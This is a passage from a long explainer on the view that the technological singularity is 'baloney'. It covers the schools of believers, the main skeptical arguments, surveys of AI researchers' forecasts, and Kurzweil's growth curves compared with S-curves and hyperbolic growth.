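# The view that the technological singularity is "all baloney": its arguments, its following and its quarrel with technology entrepreneurs

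## What is the "it's all baloney" position on the singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than people, transforms human life beyond recognition or prediction. The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that they had discussed how accelerating technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its present sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that people would soon create minds greater than their own by building intelligent computers, letting large networks "wake up", joining people closely to machines, or improving the brain biologically. Those minds would then drive progress faster than any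 human could follow, partly by creating still better minds. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Many people who expect a singularity also support transhumanism, the movement that expects and favours using technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing and death. The inventor Ray Kurzweil combined the two in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises Kurzweil's forecast that by about 2045, advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology will let people leave biology behind, upload their brains to computers and live for ever. But neither idea requires the other. Vinge expected a singularity and listed human extinction among its possible results, and someone could want a much longer life without expecting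 a singularity.

The baloney position is the view that no singularity is coming, because the idea is incoherent, impossible or without evidence. Believers have defended at least three versions of the singularity, so exactly what skeptics deny depends on the version.

### Three schools of believers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), got tired of people conflating different ideas of the singularity. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted believers into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

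Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the coming decades will bring more change than past decades did, not roughly the same amount, as people expect. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

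Vinge's school is called the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the present, in ways that go beyond better gadgets. Its strong claim is that the future after smarter minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable. This claim rests on an analogy with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Likewise, nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do.

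The intelligence explosion is the school of the British mathematician I. J. Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Since intelligence is the source of technology, a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter designers build better tools for making designers smarter. In the strong version, the loop runs away because each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom does in a nuclear chain reaction. At an average of 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in all (1/(1 − 0.9)) before the chain dies out, while at 1.1 the chain keeps growing until something outside it interferes. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that physical limits interfere only after the process has produced a superintelligence, an intelligence far above the best human minds in nearly every field.

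Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast conflicts with the strong event horizon claim, because it requires outguessing a superhuman mind. It also conflicts with the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress should no longer follow Moore's law once the researchers think at the speed of transistors. The strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. If nothing after the first superhuman mind is predictable, no one can predict that this mind will rapidly improve itself.

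If the three strong claims really do exclude one another, a skeptic can conclude that at least two are false without looking at any evidence. But this doesn't refute the core claims, and an argument that refutes Kurzweil's curves and the dates he draws from them may not affect Good's feedback loop at all.

### The fourth school

In 2011 the mathematician John Baez introduced an interview with Yudkowsky by describing the three schools, then added an "even more popular" one made up of people who think the whole idea is baloney. He made the remark in passing and gave no figures. He thought most members of this school had never considered the matter seriously, though a few had worked out objections. It isn't clear whether he counted himself among them. He wrote that he liked the believers for caring about the future and expecting it to be very different from the present, and he wished they talked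 more with people who had other visions of it.

RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site devoted largely to debunking, adopted the joke. Its article *Singularity* cites Baez for a fourth school of thought, which holds that "it's all a load of bollocks", and adds that high-tech billionaires do not much like this position.

Baez distinguished the skeptics from a group that outsiders easily confuse with them. Like the believers, people in this group think a singularity is possible, but they think it would be very bad and want to stop it. They disagree with Vinge, who argued that prevention would fail because the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are so large that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

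Yudkowsky's essay also has a fourth item, but it differs from Baez's. He called it "Apocalyptism" and described it as the "fourth meaning" of the word. It is his caricature of what a casual reader takes away from a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity: some crazy nerds believe that some huge, unspecified nerd thing is about to happen, and it's all geek religion. Apocalyptism is a garbled account of what believers think, whereas the baloney position is that believers are wrong. Someone who has met only the garbled account will probably call the singularity baloney, and would fit Baez's description of the majority who never looked into it. But an objection to Apocalyptism doesn't apply to any of the three schools, because none of them holds that view.

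The baloney position only has to deny that a break in history is coming, so skeptics can differ about what will happen instead. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a post on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, adds a "no singularity" school to his list as a control group. In the milder version of that school, nobody uploads a mind, no godlike AI or catastrophe arrives soon, and growth slows towards a linear rate or less, ending in permanent stagnation. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who calls the singularity incoherent, is more optimistic about growth and thinks that AI techniques may speed it up for a time.

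### Four strengths of denial

People who call the singularity baloney can mean four quite different things by it, and different evidence bears on each.

Some people who call the singularity baloney mean that the idea is incoherent. They think it contains no claim definite enough to be true or false.

Others mean that the singularity is a clear enough idea but impossible in principle. Vinge himself pointed to the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against the possibility of machine minds. If no machine can match a person, none can surpass one, and runaway growth in intelligence never starts. RationalWiki attributes this belief to "critics" in general, which is too sweeping, as plenty of critics grant that a machine mind is possible. Even a proof that computers cannot have minds would not rule out another of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence,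 which is to improve the biological brain.

A more modest skeptic holds that the singularity is possible but unsupported. RationalWiki makes this objection to the intelligence explosion, arguing that nobody has shown that intelligence can be made to improve itself repeatedly. *Singular Simplicity*, by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), attacks the extrapolation behind the idea. It presents the singularity as the result of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion, a story that owes much of its appeal to its simplicity. The article appeared under the verdict that this story is wrong, so Nordmann is hardly neutral, but readers can check growth curves for themselves.

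Finally, some people think the singularity is too remote to matter. Aaronson found Kurzweil a humane idealist and his book sometimes wise, but still wanted attention to stay on nearer problems such as climate change and elections. *AGI will not happen in your lifetime* is a conversation published by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models. In it, Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, put AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) "a few generations" away, while Marcus thought it might well come before the end of the century. Booch said explicitly that the mind is computable and that people will someday likely build an artificial one. One commenter in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to Vinge, sees the singularity as remote from most people's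 lives. The commenter allows that a fraction of humanity might pass beyond our view, but thinks the rest would barely notice.

These positions are harder to combine than skeptics sometimes assume. A meaningless sentence cannot also be improbable, so somebody who calls the singularity incoherent and then puts the odds at one in a thousand is contradicting themselves. A skeptic can combine the positions consistently by saying that the word covers several claims, each of which turns out to be false or unsupported once someone states it clearly. A sufficiently capable machine would refute the people who said "impossible", and steady progress could move people who said "unsupported" or "too remote". But no machine can settle the charge of incoherence, because it depends on definitions.

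### Is the idea incoherent?

The simplest complaint is that futurists borrowed the word "singularity" but confuse it with an event horizon. In Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder groans at futurists who say that we can't see past the singularity just as we can't see past a black hole's event horizon. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well; 1/x has one at x = 0, where its value grows without limit. An event horizon is a boundary that hides the inside of a black hole from anyone outside, and nothing has to become infinite there.

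Tim Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, adds that progress will run into physical limits before it becomes infinitely fast, so a literal singularity will never arrive. This is correct, but it isn't clear who believes otherwise. To mock believers, RationalWiki quotes a forum comment that a singularity marks the place where your model stops applying, "not infinity arriving in real life". Yet Vinge defines the singularity in the same way, as a point where "our models must be discarded".

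Believers have argued about the label too. In 2004 Brad Templeton wrote *We need a better word than "Singularity"* and suggested the image of a blind corner, a sharp turn that a driver can't see around until reaching it. Brian Atkins replied that if a rapidly self-improving process drove the change, the word would be very close to its mathematical roots. Neither thought a poor label would make the forecast false.

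Szabo's objection goes deeper. He thinks it "by no means off the wall" that computers can help make better computers, since they have done so since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, but he sees nothing singular about this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has called the singularity a period rather than a point in time (Kurzweil's own definition also makes it a period), and Szabo asks why anyone would then use a word for a point. If the word instead means a limit to prediction, he says, it describes nothing new, because the stock market is a rolling singularity and so is most of the weather.

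One answer is that unpredictability comes in degrees. Nobody knows next month's share prices, but investors have a fair idea of how shares behave over decades, and arguments about the climate concern a few degrees of warming rather than hundreds. Vinge's thesis is that we cannot predict even whether there would be any people after the singularity. That is a much greater degree of unpredictability, and the claim does not contradict itself. Szabo replies that large, unforeseen changes have happened before. Few people in the 1440s could have described a society in which nearly everyone reads, yet that change came gradually and without a singularity. This is a good point, but it makes the dispute one about how large and sudden the next change will be. Those are questions of fact, so the idea of a singularity is not meaningless.

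Critics of the singularity often repeat Booch's remark, but it is weaker in context. He told Marcus that the term is "sufficiently imprecise" and carries so much emotional and historical baggage that rational discussion becomes hard. He made the same complaint about AGI, yet kept discussing AGI for the rest of the conversation. Marcus answered with a definition he had used when offering Elon Musk a bet, which was intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's or better. People can dispute that wording, but a term isn't hopelessly imprecise if someone can bet on it. Marcus partly agreed with the complaint. He doubted that there would be a single magic moment, because he expected different abilities to improve at different times.

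RationalWiki wittily defines the singularity as the point beyond which we can know nothing about the world, then adds that believers "of course" write at length about the world after it. This criticism applies to Vinge, who admits that he can offer only analogies about the post-human era but then writes several paragraphs about it, including a passage on human-equivalent minds that serve as components of larger ones. Writing about that era is inconsistent with the strong event horizon claim, taken literally.

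But the problem comes from the word "absolutely", and it goes away if the claim is that we could know little. One post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* suggests that we might be like ants to such minds and still draw some simple conclusions about their behaviour, without coming close to understanding their thoughts. Similarly, in the chess analogy, an amateur who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict who will win. So RationalWiki's remark gives believers a good reason to drop the strong event horizon claim. It doesn't affect the accelerating change school, whose members think the future is predictable, and it barely affects the intelligence explosion thesis, which is about how superhuman minds would arise.

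Another objection is that the idea is vague. World of Weird Things' *the technological singularity, revisited again* (2010) complains that advocates talk a lot but give little detail, and that the original idea is so open-ended that nobody would recognize the event if it happened. Tyler says that constant redefinition leaves critics with "something of a moving target". The complaint seems a fair description of the popular literature, both the me-too slogans and the serious work, but Vinge's essay is more specific than it suggests.

 

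Vernor Vinge described what we should expect to see if the singularity were not coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the complexity of design. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up", and the result would look like a golden age and also be an end of progress. He also gave a range of years and said he would be surprised if the singularity happened outside it. His thesis may well be false, but it isn't empty, because he specified what would count against it.

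Yudkowsky agrees with the critics about many definitions of the singularity. An old FAQ by the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, defined it as the moment when technological development is at its fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky objects that nothing follows from this, because it is only a definition, and a thesis needs premises and a conclusion.

Good's argument passes that test, and it is the best reply to the charge of incoherence. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) runs as follows:

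1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The move to step 3 is sound if people designed the first such machine. That machine would then be the best that human designers had produced, and a far better designer should be able to improve on it. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. None of this relies on black holes, infinite speed or an unknowable future.

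Some skeptics work with an argument in this form. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a critic's talk, sets out the case for superintelligence as numbered premises, including that the brain is an ordinary, if extraordinarily complicated, configuration of matter. The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further and assigns probabilities to the steps. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he thinks a reasonable person could give the first step, building human-level machines, any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. He can imagine an AI skeptic choosing 0.2, but he would have a hard time taking 0.01 seriously, because such confidence would require an insight into human thought that he believes nobody yet has.

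Nielsen's range is hard to reconcile with the claim that the singularity is impossible, but it allows for many other views. A doubter who gives each of three successive steps a probability of 0.2, conditional on the one before, arrives at 0.008 for all three without calling any step absurd. In Good's version, the obvious place to doubt is the move from step 3 to step 4. Even if a machine could design a better one, the next improvement might be smaller or take longer. Good writes "unquestionably" where his argument needs a premise that he never states.

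## How many people hold it, and who are they?

Baez thought the baloney school was more popular than the other three, but he cited no survey. To test this, a pollster would have to ask a random sample of the public whether they had heard of a technological singularity and whether they expected one. People who had never heard of it would need a separate answer, because having no opinion about an idea is different from thinking it is baloney. Baez's baloney school seems to include both groups. Even if he was right, it could be the largest of the four schools without being a majority.

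Few polls have asked directly whether people reject the idea of a singularity, and most have surveyed AI researchers. Some of their questions measure doubt that machines will ever match people, others measure doubt that a rapid intelligence explosion would follow, and many measure only doubt about the predicted dates. A researcher can easily have one of these doubts without the others.

### Do AI researchers expect an explosion?

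Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, came closest to asking about the singularity itself. In May and June 2016 they surveyed researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions.

One question was about the chance that the "intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct", as the paper's results table words it. This is Good's argument, except that the survey starts it from what it calls high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers were:

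| Answer | Probability range | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. But only the 26% who gave it a probability of 20% or less could plausibly think it was baloney. Some of them may not have thought so either, because 20% is a high probability to give an argument one considers nonsense. Even if all of them did, they would be slightly fewer than those who thought the argument was probably right.

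The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, though he allows that others may disagree. He also says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the hypothesis, which is consistent with the 2016 figures.

Two more questions from 2016 concerned the years after high-level machine intelligence is achieved. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. The median chance of a dramatic increase in global technological progress was 20% after two years but 80% after thirty. So the typical respondent thought that a sudden break, which Vinge predicted, was unlikely, but that a large acceleration within a few decades was likely.

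Grace and colleagues checked how representative their respondents were by comparing them with a sample of people who didn't reply. The respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). The paper treats these differences as small, and neither seniority nor citations predicted when people expected high-level machine intelligence. This makes it less likely that the differences skewed the predicted dates, but the two groups could still disagree about the explosion argument. Although the respondents were specialists, a third said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about when such machines would arrive. This gives some support to Baez's suspicion that people hold views on this subject without much thought.

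Experts made a bolder forecast in an older poll, reported by Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The four groups questioned in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than thirty years later. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in AI. He suspected that researchers who didn't specialise in general intelligence would be more cautious, and his own survey supported this, at least on dates, with medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

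*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then at mathematics, and eventually at developing AI, turning from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, which is also where Good's argument has its gap. Twenty-five interviews can't establish how many researchers are on each side.

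### Do they deny AGI, or only that it is near?

Surveys about dates are much more common. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has repeated its 2016 survey several times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the round that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Of these, 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

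Readers can compare the results of that round and earlier ones with those in two other papers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey of machine-learning researchers from late 2019, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers AI Impacts' 2023 round.

| Year of survey | Source | Year by which respondents gave a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040–2050 |
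| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 2061 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 2059 |
| 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2047 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | 2042 |

Müller and Bostrom used a slightly looser definition, requiring a machine to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Other things being equal, this should make their date earlier.

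These numbers matter to skeptics who think the singularity is too remote to worry about, but not much to those who think there will be no intelligence explosion. Someone can expect human-level machines in 2042 and still expect ordinary progress afterward.

Even the dates depend heavily on the question, so a believer and a skeptic could quote the same survey accurately and still disagree. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the date for machines beating people at every task was 2042, but the date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2098, 56 years later. This is very odd, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The researchers who ran the survey say it isn't clear why the gap is so large.

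The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is a better source on outright denial of AGI. It covers a survey of the institute's standing expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The typical expert therefore did not deny AGI but had real doubt about it, leaving a 20% chance that the century would end without agreement that it exists.

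In an earlier survey by the institute, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. This is a forecast of what other panelists will say, not a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute changed its report to make this clear after a critic complained, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The answer concerns only the speed of progress before 2030, so it doesn't show what experts think about AGI later in the century.

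A smaller poll, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, found very little outright denial among 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. According to the Romanian technology site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 3.9% (four people) said AGI was impossible and 2.9% (three people) said AI would never improve itself recursively. Another 26.2% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, but the poll defined it only as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human help. The definition did not require the improvements to speed up.

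The Cybernews poll also separates doubts about today's methods from doubts about AGI. In it, 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Only 3.9% called AGI impossible, so at least 48% of the sample thought AGI needed a breakthrough but didn't rule it out. Counting every critic of current AI as a member of the fourth school would therefore make the school look far bigger than it is.

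All of these surveys may lean towards believers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. This seems right, since people who think AI is a dead end rarely go into it. The review also cites a forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in which the median expert expected AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century". That fits neither camp well, because the change would be enormous but not unprecedented.

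### What does the public think?

Opinion polls on AI rarely cover the singularity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gathers results on jobs, trust, regulation and AI companions. In one global poll, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. This doesn't measure views on the singularity, since people can like chatbots while thinking the singularity is ridiculous, or dislike them because they fear it.

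In one of its questions about the speed of AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public, as well as experts and superforecasters, when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. People outside the field apparently expect slower progress, which is what we would see if Baez were right, but expecting this milestone nine years later than superforecasters do doesn't amount to dismissing it as baloney.

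Baez may well be right about the public if his school includes everyone who would be indifferent to the idea. But no poll cited here supports him if it includes only people who have considered the singularity and rejected it, and the surveys of AI researchers are then evidence against his view of that group.

### The public skeptics

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published *The Singularity*, a special report for which it collected short statements from ten well-known people, most of them from the technology industry. The editors chose whom to ask, so the statements aren't a poll, but they show what kinds of people were skeptical and what they doubted.

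Five of the ten had serious doubts. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, saw no reason to expect a singularity. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and then a company that models the brain's cortex, said there would never be one because growth always runs into limits. But he did expect machines more intelligent than people, and thought they might come quickly. Douglas Hofstadter, who builds computer models of thought, said a singularity might happen someday but probably not for a couple of centuries. His view has since moved much closer to that of the believers.

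The other two doubters ran chip companies. T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life: if it were there, we would have seen it by now. That argument is reasonable for aliens, which have had billions of years to appear, but not for a machine that nobody has built yet. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a skeptic and admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way. One reason he suggested was that evolution gave people much more than intellect, including hands that can manipulate things. He couldn't see machines matching all of that even if they became intellectually more capable than people. But Good's argument needs only the intellectual part, because people could assemble the better machines that a machine designs.

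Three others were sympathetic. John Casti, who builds simulations of complex human systems, thought the idea scientifically and philosophically sound and questioned only the timing. Gordon Bell, who had helped to design many early minicomputers, basically supported it but had trouble seeing the steps that would lead to it. Jim Fruchterman, an engineer turned social entrepreneur, thought a major shift in the rate of technological change was plausible. The last two, both investors, turned to other subjects. Eric Hahn thought improving human health and education would achieve more, and Esther Dyson was interested in a singularity from biology.

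Expertise in computers or brains clearly didn't settle the matter. Moore and Bell had both spent their careers on computers. In the same report, the neuroscientist Wolf Singer dismissed an imminent singularity as science fiction, and the science writer John Horgan reported that another neuroscientist, Christof Koch, shared his skepticism. But Koch also co-wrote an article for the report arguing that people will eventually build conscious machines. When IEEE Spectrum canvassed technologists and visionaries again in 2017, their answers were no closer together. Crowder (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that one expert expected computers to match the human brain by 2029 and another thought it would take "maybe many hundred years".

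The label "singularity skeptic" can be misleading. The technologist Ramez Naam argued the skeptical side in Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, but began by saying he was 100% sure that smarter-than-human machines were possible in principle. Pinker is not hostile to machine intelligence either. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he accepts that the brain's cognitive feats have a physical explanation and praises the idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation.

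### Pinker and the jet-packs

Pinker's short 2008 statement has become one of the best-known attacks on the singularity. He begins, "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity." He argues that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. His examples are domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, which were all standard in the futuristic fantasies of his childhood and never arrived. He ends by saying that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

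The point about imagination is correct and a good reply to anyone who offers a vivid description of the singularity as evidence for it. But neither Good nor Vinge argued that way, so a critic of Good has to show which step of his argument fails.

Pinker's list of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose only failures. To learn how often such forecasts come true, we would need a list drawn up in advance that included the ones that succeeded. AI may also be in greater demand than the technologies on his list. Engineers can build a jet-pack, but hardly anyone wants to commute in one given the price and risk, whereas many people would buy a machine that does skilled work cheaply. The failures are a reason not to be confident about any grand forecast, but they don't settle the question, and Pinker's "not the slightest reason" is a much stronger claim than they support.

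Fruchterman, in the same canvass, thought futurists were much better at projecting simple measures of progress, such as Moore's law, than changes in human society and experience. On this view, Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power deserve more trust than his forecasts of what people will do with it.

Pinker's last and best point is that more processing power doesn't by itself produce a mind. We therefore can't use a curve of chip performance to predict when human-level AI will arrive. This is a serious objection to forecasts that compare computer speed with an estimate of the brain's speed. It has less force against the intelligence explosion, which is supposed to be driven by better designs as well as faster chips.

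### The organised skeptics

The baloney position is not universal even in the skeptics' movement, the network of magazines, blogs and conferences devoted to debunking psychics, quack medicine and the like. RationalWiki comes close to it, but a contributor to the blog Skepchick who looked into the singularity in 2010 concluded, "I don't know".

The contributor had first heard of the idea a month earlier and disliked the religious tone of some believers, but tried to judge the forecast separately from the people making it. The contributor weighed the exponential growth of information technology and the mapping of the human genome against confident predictions that had failed, including the end of infectious disease, imminent cures for Alzheimer's and fusion power too cheap to meter. This list is better than Pinker's because experts had predicted these advances and people badly wanted them.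 The contributor also compared some believers to the Millerites, a nineteenth-century group that expected the end of the world, for making bold claims without due caution.

The author then went to the Singularity Summit, the believers' annual conference, expecting a cult, but found almost everyone there sober and rational. James Randi, the magician and veteran debunker of psychics, gave a talk. He was impressed by the technology but did not endorse the idea of a singularity.

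Readers of the post were less restrained. Some objected that nobody can define intelligence, or that the speed of light must eventually stop computers from improving. One bet that both he and Kurzweil would be long dead before the singularity happened. Another worried that singularity talk was spreading among skeptics, and that D. J. Grothe, a prominent figure in the skeptical movement, had declared himself a transhumanist. The movement included both an audience for the fourth school and some of its opponents.

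Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, spoke at a Singularity Summit too. *In the Year 9595* describes how he had to give his talk early because a computer scientist couldn't get a small swarm of robots to work, probably because of wireless interference. Shermer joked that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". But AI researchers' forecasts of human-level machines have moved closer. The date by which they gave even odds of such machines was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by 2024.

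## Is technological progress heading for a singularity?

Kurzweil bases his dates on growth curves rather than polls of experts. He predicts the singularity for 2045 and has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything a person can by 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his ideas, he thinks an exponential trend in technology makes the singularity inevitable. Skeptics doubt that such a trend exists, or that it could last long enough to produce a singularity if it did.

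### The law of accelerating returns

The accelerating change school holds that advances speed up further advances. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) applies this feedback loop to every evolutionary process, biological and technological. He concludes that progress grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. In a second loop, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Any single method eventually exhausts its potential, but Kurzweil thinks a new one then takes over and growth continues.

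Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He compared 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how much speed $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Over the same period, engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. So although he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, he expected computing power to keep growing.

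He then extends the law from computers to progress in general. He claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to get this figure by crediting each decade with the speed it reaches at its end, which gives 20 + 40 + 80 + ... + 10,240, or 20,460 years. Smooth doubling would give about 14,800. This discrepancy is minor. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress, whereas computer speed has a unit.

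Kurzweil uses the time between milestones in place of a unit of progress. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) charts major events from the first life to modern computing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a few decades or less.

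### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size. In symbols, dx/dt = rx, which gives

x(t) = x₀e^(rt),

where x₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at 35% a year, compounded continuously, reaches about 33 after ten years, 1,097 after twenty and 36,316 after thirty. These numbers get very large, but the curve has a finite value at every date. The same goes for the "double exponential" that Kurzweil claims to see in computing. He accepts this point, and writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". On his view the singularity would only look like a rupture to people who hadn't enhanced their own minds.

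An exponential curve has no "knee" where it turns from flat to steep, though popular accounts often say that we are at one. The quantity in the example multiplies by 33 in every ten-year period, so a chart of years 20 to 30 looks exactly like a chart of years 0 to 10 except for the numbers on the vertical axis. The point where the curve seems to take off depends on the period charted. It is around year 7 on a ten-year chart and around year 27 on a thirty-year chart.

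Growth that has a ceiling often follows an S-curve. In the standard version, the logistic function, growth depends both on the size so far and on the room left, so that dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. The solution is

x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀)e^(−rt)).

Here are the two curves with the same start and the same 35% rate, and a ceiling of 1,000 for the S-curve:

| Years | Exponential | S-curve |
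| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.75 | 5.73 |
| 10 | 33 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 523 |
| 30 | 36,316 | 973 |

After ten years the two curves differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in most historical data. Someone with only those ten years of data couldn't tell which curve they were on. They also couldn't work out how high the ceiling is, because a ceiling of 10,000 would give almost the same numbers over the same period.

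Hyperbolic growth is faster than either. Here the growth *rate* rises in proportion to size, so dx/dt = kx² and

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t).

With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.35, growth also begins at 35% a year, but it reaches 70% a year once the quantity has doubled. The quantity reaches 10 after 2.57 years and 100 after 2.83. At 2.86 years the formula divides by zero, and the curve goes to infinity. This is the only one of the three curves with a mathematical singularity. No physical quantity can become infinite, so something has to change before that date, but the formula does not indicate what.

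Kurzweil's milestone chart may be closer to a hyperbola than to an exponential curve, although people often describe his trend as exponential. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis of the milestones, credits him as one of the first to arrange them along a hyperbolic curve.

### Does every exponential turn into an S-curve?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis reviewed Kurzweil's book for an academic journal and has argued against it ever since. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he gives what he considers the simplest and most fundamental objection, that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve.

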